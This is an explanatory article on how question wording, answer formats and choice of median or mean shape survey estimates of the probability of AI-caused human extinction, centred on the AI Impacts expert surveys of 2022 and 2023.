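# How question wording and elicitation method change stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

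## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe measures

For about a decade, researchers have asked AI scientists, professional forecasters and members of the public how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. People quote the resulting probabilities in policy debates, sometimes under the nickname "p(doom)". Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to obtain such a number, including the question, the form the answer must take, any examples shown beforehand and the order of the questions. The procedure can change the answer greatly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a case it calls extreme, in which college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. They put it at 5 percent when they wrote down a percentage, and at 1 in 15 million, a figure 750,000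 times smaller, when they completed the phrase "1 in X" after reading a list of example risks.

Even if the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are unreliable, the actual danger could be large or small.

### Degrees of belief

A probability of AI catastrophe can only be a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief, from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). An insurer can base a driver's 3 percent chance of an accident this year on the records of thousands of similar drivers, but no such records exist for human extinction.

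Philosophers have long tried to tie degrees of belief to something observable, usually betting. In the analysis Alan Hájek sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* units is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 5 pence is the fair price for a ticket worth £1 if it snows tomorrow has a degree of belief in snow of 0.05.

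Defining a person's probability by her bets works badly for the end of the world. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, but he could never have spent the winnings. Hájek adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, that on some views a bet only measures the probability that the event happens and the prize is then paid. For human extinction that probability is zero, whatever the person thinks about extinction itself. Some philosophers instead use the price the person would regard as fair, whether or not she ever bets. This avoids the problem, but researchers then have no behaviour to observe and must rely on what the person says.

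The betting analysis also assumes that each person has one fair price for each event. Someone may have no fair price, or a range of them. She might buy the ticket at 2 pence, refuse to sell it below 15, and have no opinion about the prices in between. A survey with one answer box will still get a single number from her.

### Why nobody can score the answer

A forecast of an ordinary event can be scored once the outcome is known. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gave rain a 70 percent chance on a day when it rained scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Over many days, good forecasters get lower average scores than bad ones.

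Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 until 2101, and then only if humanity survives. Survival would also be very weak evidence of which forecasters were more accurate. The squared error would be only 0.0025 for someone who said 5 percent and practically zero for someone who said 1 in 15 million, a difference so small that a single forecast about rain could reverse it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that if the two answered separate sets of questions, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the Brier score had a 95 percent chance of favouring the better one. The number is that large because, when the questions are separate, luck on ordinary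 events outweighs the tiny difference on rare ones. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 forecasts each would be enough. No real forecaster has a record that long on comparable events, and real forecasters do not know the true probabilities.

So far, a good record on short-run questions gives little reason to prefer one person's estimate of extinction risk to another's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity and the rest superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The organisers have since scored 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between accuracy on those questions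 and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

The tournament's organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This allows scoring without waiting decades for the outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it provides neither a set of comparable past events nor a way to detect forecasters who overestimate the probability of rare events. Until outcomes are known, researchers can at least check whether a person's answers, or those of similar people, are consistent with each other. To do so, they need to know which changes to a question should change the answer.

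### What a change to the question can do

A stated probability depends heavily on which outcome the question names. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. Disempowerment means the permanent loss of human control over the future, which people could survive. In the forecasting studies, catastrophe means the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

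Other researchers combine outcomes in one question. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who expects humans to lose control but survive should therefore give a higher probability for that question than for one about deaths alone.

The table sets out seven features of a question that can change the answer, with an invented pair of questions for each.

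| Feature | One version | Another version | How the answers should compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | How likely is AI to kill all humans by 2100? | How likely is AI to kill more than a tenth of humans by 2100? | The second is at least as high |
| Cause named | How likely is human extinction by 2100? | How likely is human extinction due to AI by 2100? | The second is no higher |
| Time horizon | How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2050? | How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? | The second is at least as high |
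| Conditions assumed | How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? | Suppose AI outperforms humans at every task by 2040. How likely is it to cause extinction by 2100? | They may differ either way |
| Response format | Give your answer as a percentage. | Complete the phrase "1 in __". | Equal |
| Example values | For comparison, a die lands on four 1 time in 6. | For comparison, a lottery ticket wins 1 time in 50 million. | Equal |
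| Order | The extinction question comes first. | The extinction question follows ten questions about AI accidents. | Equal |

The conditions in a question are easy to overlook. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans will exist by 2040, a 10 percent chance of extinction if they do, and no chance otherwise. That person should answer 3 percent when asked for the chance of extinction and 10 percent when asked for the chance if such machines exist by 2040, though both answers express the same belief. Grace and colleagues told respondents to one of their questions to assume that such machines will exist at some point, so the answers are not directly comparable with answers given without that assumption.

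Response format can change how people read and write a probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting risks, notes that 5 percent, 1 in 20 and 5 in 100 are the same risk. It recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made this mistake when filling in a "1 in X" blank would raise X to express more worry, and so report a lower probability.

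Example values can change answers through anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. But examples can also help people use the scale. Someone who has never had to tell one in a thousand from one in a million may use it better after seeing where familiar risks fall. Earlier questions may likewise remind people of something relevant that they would otherwise have forgotten. So if adding an example or changing the question order changes the answers, we need further evidence to decide which set better reflects what people think.

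### Equivalent questions and nested questions

The equivalence test applies to two questions that describe the same event under the same assumptions and should therefore receive the same answer. One example is asking for a probability as a percentage or as "1 in X". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) reports another, from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone had a given chance of being reached, and others gave the chance that it would be reached by a given year. Both kinds of answer give points on the same curve of probability over time, and Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically equivalent, but the answers implied different curves depending on which question was asked.

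If event A is part of event B, the nesting test requires that P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, if AI kills all humans by 2050, it has also killed them by 2100, so the first event cannot be more probable than the second. The same rule applies to a narrower outcome within a wider one and to a named cause within all causes. People can reasonably disagree about the size of the gap, which the test does not determine.

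Answers are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The reason for wanting coherence comes from betting, where someone with incoherent probabilities can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a traveller thinks 6 pence is the fair price for a £1 bet that snow will close an airport in January, and 4 pence the fair price for a £1 bet that snow will close it at any time this winter. A bookmaker sells her the January bet and buys the winter bet from her, which leaves her 2 pence down. If snow closes the airport in January, the two £1 payments cancel and she has lost 2 pence. She loses the same amount if snow never closes it. If snow closes it only in February, she also owes the bookmaker £1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, who founded this way of thinking about probability in the 1920s, thought it absurd that the choices of anyone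 who broke these rules "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

Passing both tests shows that a respondent's answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be far from the truth. A respondent who writes 50 percent in every box passes both, and so does one who writes zero. Failing is more informative, because two conflicting answers to the same question cannot both be right.

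### Comparing groups and comparing one person's answers

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by phrasing alone, between questions that should receive the same answer or answers in a fixed order. To establish one, a researcher has to rule out other differences between the groups of respondents that could explain the result. This is hard when each wording is used in a different year. Grace and colleagues ran near-identical surveys in 2022 and 2023. Between the two, the sample grew from 738 researchers at two publication venues to 2,778 at six, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. If they had also changed a question's wording, nobody could have said how much of any shift came from that change.

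In a split-sample experiment, the researcher gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups within the same survey. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in expertise, mood, knowledge of the news and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the version. Chance can still produce large differences when groups are small and opinions vary widely.

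This is a between-person comparison because each respondent sees only one version. Nobody can adjust a second answer to match the first, but the comparison cannot show that any individual contradicted themselves. Even if one group gives a higher answer to the narrower question than another group gives to the wider one, each respondent may still be coherent.

A within-person comparison puts both questions to the same respondent. If she gives 10 percent for extinction by 2050 and 5 percent for extinction by 2100, her answers are inconsistent, because the later date includes the earlier one, and differences between groups cannot explain the inconsistency. But people who see both questions may notice the connection and make their answers consistent, and the first number may anchor the second. Within-person studies therefore tend to understate how far wording alone can move an answer, and careful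 researchers also randomise the order of the questions. Some surveys include both within-person and between-person comparisons. Grace and colleagues asked all their respondents about the long-run effects of advanced AI, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and then randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about extinction.

### The median and the mean

Most studies reduce a group's answers to one figure, and the choice of figure can matter as much as the wording. Suppose seven people give the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 2 percent, while the mean is about 11 percent, higher than six of the seven answers. The mean depends mainly on the high answers. If the most worried person moves from 60 to 95 percent, the mean rises to about 16 percent. If instead the people at 0.1 and 1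 percent both move to one in a million, cutting their estimates by factors of a thousand and ten thousand, the mean falls only from 11.2 to 11.0 percent. The median stays at 2 percent in both cases because the middle answer hasn't changed.

Answers in the "1 in X" format can be averaged in two ways that give very different results. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000,000, the average of their probabilities is about 5 percent, while the average of their two values of X gives about 1 in 500,000. The median avoids this problem, at least with an odd number of answers, because the middle person is the same either way. Cooke (2026) finds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in expert forecasts of measurable quantities look very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous misses are common enough to dominate the total. The average of simulated samples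 of that kind may never settle down, however many forecasts it includes. Extreme answers can distort an average of probabilities less than an average of X, because probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent and X has no upper limit.

The choice between mean and median can also affect whether opinion appears to have changed. On the question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the mean probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while the median was 5 percent in both years.

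## Three wordings of the extinction question put to AI researchers

Both of those figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. Its headline result is that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something comparable at about 5 percent. Grace and her co-authors have asked for that probability in several ways, and the answers differ.

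### Who answered

In 2022 Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 17 percent replied. For 2023 they wrote to everyone who had published at six venues and for whom they could find an email address. They had 18,459 working addresses and a response rate of 15 percent.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, she posted AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to the survey's critics, which described the results as "coming soon". They had still not appeared in March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction-market question, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed its deadline to wait for them. The 2023 results are therefore the most recent available.

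The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent charitable donation, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95 percent finished it, compared with 73 percent in 2022. Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

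Grace and colleagues checked public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Their underrepresentation probably lowered the results slightly, since respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, against 5 percent for those from North America and Europe.

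Random assignment doesn't correct for any bias from the 85 percent who never replied, but a difference between the groups can still be evidence that wording matters, even if none of the groups is representative of AI researchers.

### The three versions

Every version began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents typed in a number. In 2023 about half of them got the any-cause wording and about a quarter got each of the others.

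| Wording | Phrase that sets it apart | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | "future AI advances causing" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | the any-cause wording plus "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

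Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share who gave more than 10 percent and in others as the share who gave at least 10 percent. "At least" must be correct, because the reported share for the loss-of-control wording is 51 percent, and that group's median is 10 percent, so no more than half of them can have answered above 10.

### The loss-of-control wording breaks the nesting rule

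Losing control of AI systems is one of several ways in which AI advances could end or disempower humanity. Another is for a government to use AI to design a weapon that kills everyone, with the AI doing exactly what its operators wanted. The loss-of-control wording therefore covers only part of what the any-cause wording covers, and under the nesting test its answer should be the same or lower. It was higher on every measure in the table.

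The medians make this violation look bigger than it is. The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the share of people giving 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent. Answers cluster on round numbers and very few people say 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once that share passes one half.

The means are a better guide to the size of the gap, and they make it possible to test whether chance could explain it. The standard error of a mean measures how much the mean would typically vary from one random sample to another, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. Grace and colleagues give standard deviations of 23 points for the any-cause wording (1,321 answers) and 26 points for loss of control (661 answers). The standard errors are therefore 0.63 and 1.01 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.63²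 + 1.01²), or about 1.2 points. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times as much. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in a hundred.

The four-point gap in the share giving 10 percent or more is weaker evidence by itself, because its standard error is about 2.4 points. But the 2022 survey, with different respondents, found a gap in the same direction. The mean was 15.7 percent among the 149 people who answered the any-cause wording and 20.5 percent among the 162 who answered the loss-of-control wording. This gap of 4.8 points has a standard error of 2.7, so chance could have produced it. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap in means of about 3.5 points, slightly more than three standard errors.

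The effect of wording is probably real, but it is small compared with the disagreement among researchers. The middle half of answers spans 19 percentage points for the any-cause wording and 29 for the loss-of-control wording.

This has at least two possible explanations. Naming loss of control may remind people of a route to disaster that they would have overlooked or dismissed when asked about "AI advances" in general. In that case the any-cause answers are too low, the loss-of-control answers are too high, or both, and the group is incoherent in the way the nesting test is meant to catch. Alternatively, some respondents may have thought the loss-of-control wording asked how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI. A higher number would be a sensible answer to that question. Grace and colleagues tested their questions on people who explained aloud how they understood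 them, which makes a widespread misreading less likely. But even if only a minority read the question as a conditional, that would be enough to raise the mean by three points.

The split sample can't decide between these explanations.

### The 100-year limit

The 100-year wording passes the nesting test. Its mean is 1.8 points below that of the any-cause wording (standard error about 1.1), a difference that could be due to chance. The share of respondents giving 10 percent or more is six points lower (standard error about 2.4), which is less likely to be due to chance. On balance, respondents seem to have taken some account of the time limit.

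The 100-year limit made little difference to respondents' answers, as the mean with the limit is almost nine-tenths of the mean without it. This may be reasonable. The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and someone who expects that may well expect any danger to come within the century. But a respondent who ignored the phrase "within the next 100 years" would give the same answer. Shorter limits, such as 10 or 20 years, would have been a better test of whether respondents took the time limit into account.

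AI Impacts applies the nesting rule to all three wordings. Anyone who gives at least 5 percent to extinction within 100 years, or to extinction through loss of control, should give at least 5 percent to extinction from AI by any route at any time. AI Impacts therefore counts the median researcher, whichever question they got, as putting the overall risk at 5 percent or more. The step from loss of control to any cause is doubtful, because it assumes that individuals follow a rule that the groups' answers had just violated. The conclusion about the median does not depend on that step, since the group asked about any cause gave 5 percent directly.

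### The same wording without random assignment

Answers are harder to compare when the groups are not random, as a survey of the audience at a Harvard event shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers adapted the any-cause wording by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offering ranges in place of a blank. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers.

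The organisers give five possible reasons for the gap: respondents had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, they came from a different population, the question had an extra word, the answers came in ranges, and more than two years had passed. All five changed at once, so nobody can say how much the extra word or the ranges contributed. The self-selected audience seems likely to account for most of the gap, but that is a guess.

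### The question that everyone answered

Grace and colleagues also asked every respondent a more general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI. They asked respondents to assume that machines of the kind in the 2047 forecast will exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five descriptions of the effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

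In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent, the same as for two of the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers were close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But the mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent, while the mean over everyone who answered one of the three extinction questions was about 16.6 percent, even though nearly all of them were the same people answering minutes apart. This gap of more than seven points is over twice the gap between the any-cause and loss-of-control wordings.

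The difference also runs in the wrong direction. Extinction and permanent disempowerment should both count as extremely bad, so the wider category should get the larger number. The comparison isn't exact, because the question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that AI reaches a certain level of intelligence. Someone could coherently give extinction the higher number if they thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity without ever reaching that level than after reaching it, but few people can hold that view strongly enough to produce this result.

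The general question also differs in format, because people had to make five numbers add up to 100, so a higher figure for disaster left less for the other four. Some respondents may have put disempowerment under "on balance bad". Order might matter too, since the general question came early in the survey and the extinction questions at the end. Grace and colleagues randomised none of these features, so we can't tell which of them explain the difference in answers. But each respondent answered both questions and the anonymised data are public, so anyone could count how many gave extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad" outcomes as a whole.

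Whether AI researchers appear to have become less worried depends on which of the two kinds of question they were asked. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of people giving it 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a five-point drop in the mean is too large to be chance, however widely the answers were spread. Yet the mean for the any-cause extinction wording rose over the same period, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. The margin of error on that change is about four points either way, so it rules out a five-point fall. A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain this, because the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

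In a separate 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar list of outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2 percent. The Expert Survey's median was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For "extremely good" outcomes, Zhang's median was 20 percent, the same as the Expert Survey's in 2016, so her respondents did not give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes in general. Differences in the questionnaire, the respondents or the year could explain the lower figure.

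### A change of wording that made no difference

Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". They defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems and gave four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. A random half of respondents also saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing biases in AI models.

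The average answers of the two halves differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. The addition could have mattered, because bias is a familiar, present-day problem that some researchers sceptical about existential risk care about a great deal. Grace and colleagues merged the two groups, and about 70 percent of the combined respondents wanted more priority for safety research.

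The example about bias had no large effect, but with 1,329 people we cannot rule out a small one. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.14 standard deviations in one direction or 0.08 in the other. The loss-of-control wording raised the mean answer to the extinction question by about 0.13 standard deviations, and an effect of that size is still possible here. Respondents were also choosing among five verbal options, which may be easier to do consistently than writing down a probability.

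### Does the question invite alarming answers?

The 2023 results drew a lot of criticism when they came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement think speculative future dangers distract from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

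Asking for the probability of human extinction suggests that extinction is a serious possibility. A researcher who has hardly considered the matter and doesn't want to look complacent may write a small round number. A percentage box does little to encourage her to write 0.001, even if that is closer to what she would say after reflection. College graduates gave far lower answers in the "1 in X" format, which makes this worry hard to dismiss.

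AI Impacts replies that people who meant one in a million but felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would choose 5. It adds that many respondents entered 10 percent or more, and that it seems unlikely these were also clumsy attempts at a tiny number. It also notes that the effect on college graduates has appeared only once, as far as Grace knows, and that even if the effect is general, someone would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable.

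These are good arguments against the idea that respondents round up from a tiny number, but weaker ones against the idea that many had no number in mind, since someone without a view could write 5 or 10 as easily as 1.

A further reply is that the 5 percent figure did not come from an influx of people alarmed about AI. When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, their median on the extinction questions was still 5 percent. It also calculates that the medians would stay at 5 percent even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried.

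But the same result makes the figure harder to interpret. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". People in that group gave the same median as everyone else, though their answers can hardly reflect careful thought.

Grace and colleagues also point out that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities. On the extinction questions, the median was 9 percent among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5 percent among those who had thought little. If the probabilities were artefacts of careless first answers, one might expect reflection to lower them. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, some people may think about AI risk because they are already worried, so the difference is weak evidence about the effects of reflection.

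Their figures on this point for the general question don't fit together. In one table, 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5 percent. With that median, at most half the group could have answered above 10 percent, so if both tables describe the same people, one of them must be wrong.

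Comparing the three wordings can't test the complaint that the format raises researchers' answers, because all three name extinction and ask for a percentage. A test would have to give a random group of researchers a "1 in X" blank or a list of familiar risks for comparison. AI researchers work with numbers every day, so their answers might change less than the public's did.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

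The other long-running dispute is about the outcome the questions describe. All three combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but people often shorten the result to a 5 percent chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues report the answers under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", which makes the same shortening more likely.

AI Impacts explains that it deliberately broadened the outcome to include futures that would amount to the end of humanity even if some people were still alive. This is reasonable to ask about, since the difference between such futures and extinction may not matter much to someone deciding how much effort to put into prevention.

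AI Impacts concedes, however, that nobody can tell from the survey how much of respondents' probability was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some people mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers are often more concerned about other things. She accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, particularly if the word "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

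This concession limits what we can conclude from the 5 percent. The combined outcome includes extinction, so a coherent respondent's probability of extinction alone is no higher than the number she gave. The any-cause median is therefore an upper bound for extinction alone, and the survey provides no lower bound. Someone who gives 5 percent to the combined outcome might think that 4 points of it are extinction, or almost none.

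A 2022 forecasting tournament provides weak evidence that researchers would give a lower probability for extinction alone. Its AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues got 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. But the tournament had far fewer experts, and the uncertainty range around their median, about 0.5 to 10 percent, includes 5. The people and procedures also differed.

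All three versions in the 2023 survey contain the same combined phrase about extinction and disempowerment. A split sample could answer the question directly by asking a third of respondents to estimate extinction alone, a third disempowerment without extinction, and a third the two combined. With as many respondents as in 2023, each group would have about 900 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly three points between two means about four times in five. If the separate estimates added up to more than the combined one, that would be a sign of subadditivity. It would also mean that even a separate answer about extinction depended partly on what else was in the survey question.

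## Why the typical answer is 5 or 10 percent

Respondents to the extinction questions could type any number from 0 to 100, but their answers cluster on a few round numbers, a pattern called heaping. From 2016 to 2023, AI Impacts reported eight medians for questions about extinction or extremely bad outcomes, and every one was 5 or 10 percent.

### How large the piles are

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 25 percent of respondents gave a 0 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad" and 48 percent gave at least 10 percent, which leaves 27 percent in between. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent gave at least 5 percent and 38 percent gave at least 10, so 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10. Presumably nearly all of them answered 5.

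About 42 percent of the 2023 respondents gave an answer below 5 percent, about 20 percent answered exactly 5 percent, and about 38 percent gave a higher answer. Because so many people in the middle gave the same answer, opinion can shift a good deal without moving the median from 5 percent.

The median in 2022 was 5 percent, but it would have been 10 if slightly more than 2 percent of respondents, about a dozen of the 559, had answered 10 instead of a lower number. The medians for 2016, 2022 and 2023 would then have been 5, 10 and 5, and people would probably have described a surge of alarm that later subsided. Instead, Grace and colleagues describe the median as constant. Yet the share of researchers giving at least a 50 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

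In 2023, 48 percent of researchers with 20 or more years in their field gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The median for these senior researchers must therefore be below 5 percent, although Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude from the shares that seniority made little difference.

### How four points double the median

The loss-of-control wording of the extinction question had a median of 10 percent and the any-cause wording a median of 5 percent, though similar shares of respondents answered 10 percent or more (51 and 47 percent). In a group of 100 people ranked by their answers, 47 might answer 10 percent or more and the rest 5 percent or less. If the 50th and 51st people both answer 5 percent, the median is 5 percent. If four people then change their answers from 5 to 10 percent, the 50th and 51st answers are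 both 10 percent and the median doubles. The mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points, because the four increases of 5 points are averaged over 100 people.

The means differed by more than that, at 16.2 and 19.4 percent. Most of this gap must come from people who gave higher answers. The middle half of answers spanned 19 points for the any-cause wording and 29 for loss of control. We would see those spans if a quarter of each group answered 1 percent or less and the top quarter started at 20 percent for any cause and 30 percent for loss of control. So the difference in medians exaggerates a small shift around 5 and 10 percent and does not reflect a larger shift among the more worried respondents.

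The gap between the medians shrinks if each round answer is treated as a range. This calculation assumes that a fifth of each group wrote 5 and a fifth wrote 10, and it spreads the 5s evenly between 2.5 and 7.5 and the 10s between 7.5 and 12.5. In the any-cause group, 53 percent answered below 10, so the 5s run from the 33rd to the 53rd percentile. The median falls 85 percent of the way through them, at about 6.8 percent. In the loss-of-control group, the median falls 5 percent of the way through the 10s, at about 7.8 percent. The medians then differ by about one point instead of five. The one-fifth share for 5 comes from the general question and the share for 10 is a guess, but any shares of roughly this size give a similar result.

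The median also doubled between these two wordings in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be noise or the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge an event more likely when its description fits a familiar picture. The same doubling a year later is not strong evidence that the wording had an effect. When about half of a group answers 10 percent or more, whether its median is 10 or lower is close to a coin toss, so two such groups would show this pattern by luck about one time in four. The combined difference in means is better evidence.

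Comparisons between groups of respondents need the same caution. Hardly anyone answers 9 percent, so the median of 9 among researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines probably fell between the common answers of 5 and 10, with about half of them answering 10 or more. Among those who had thought little, the median of 5 is consistent with either 35 or 49 percent answering 10 or more.

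### The margin of error around a heaped median

The textbook standard error of a median is 1/(2*f*√*n*), where *n* is the number of answers and *f* is the density of answers around the median. The formula assumes that answers are spread smoothly. With heaped answers, *f* is very large at 5 and close to zero at 7, so the formula can give the same survey a standard error close to zero or a very large one.

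The median for the loss-of-control wording is much more likely to change in a repeat survey than the median for the any-cause wording. For the loss-of-control wording, 51 percent of 661 people gave 10 percent or more, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the true share is 51 percent, about three in ten new samples would have a share below half, and so a median below 10 percent. For the any-cause wording, 47 percent of 1,321 people gave 10 percent or more, and a new sample would have a median of 10 percent only about one time in 70.

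Many researchers use a bootstrap instead. They draw thousands of new samples from the answers they collected, find the median of each, and report the range that contains 95 percent of these medians. A bootstrapped median can only be an answer that somebody gave or the midpoint between two such answers, so the ends of the range tend to fall on popular numbers. Grace and colleagues quote bootstrapped intervals from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The interval around the AI experts' 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.49 to exactly 10 percent, and the one around the nuclear and biological experts' 2 percent ran from exactly 1 to 4.03 percent. The end point of exactly 10 probably reflects the popularity of that number more than the precise limit of expert opinion.

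### Working out how coarsely a person rounds

Heaping, the clustering of answers on round numbers, is common when surveys ask for percentages. In the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, respondents gave the percent chance that they would live to 75 or beyond. Of their answers, 22 percent were exactly 50, and only 1.4 percent were not divisible by 5.

Someone who answers 5 may mean exactly 5 or something nearby, and her other answers can help show which. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari worked out each person's rounding habits from all of her answers in the 2006 interviews. If these were all multiples of 10, and at least one was not 0, 50 or 100, they inferred that she rounded to the nearest 10 or more finely. They then replaced each answer with the range of beliefs that would round to it.

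Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the method to the seven rounds of interviews from 2002 to 2014, averaging 107 answers per person. About half of the respondents rounded more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5 percent did the opposite, so the new method treats the ends and the middle separately. For example, someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about her finances seems to round to the nearest 5 at the ends and the nearest 10 in the middle. The method therefore treats her 5 as a range from 2.5 to 7.5 and her 30 as a range from 25 to 35.

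The same arithmetic shows what the popular answers to an extinction question could stand for.

| Answer given | Person rounds to nearest 1 | Person rounds to nearest 5 | Person rounds to nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 0.5% | 0 to 2.5% | 0 to 5% |
| 5% | 4.5 to 5.5% | 2.5 to 7.5% | Never gives this answer |
| 10% | 9.5 to 10.5% | 7.5 to 12.5% | 5 to 15% |

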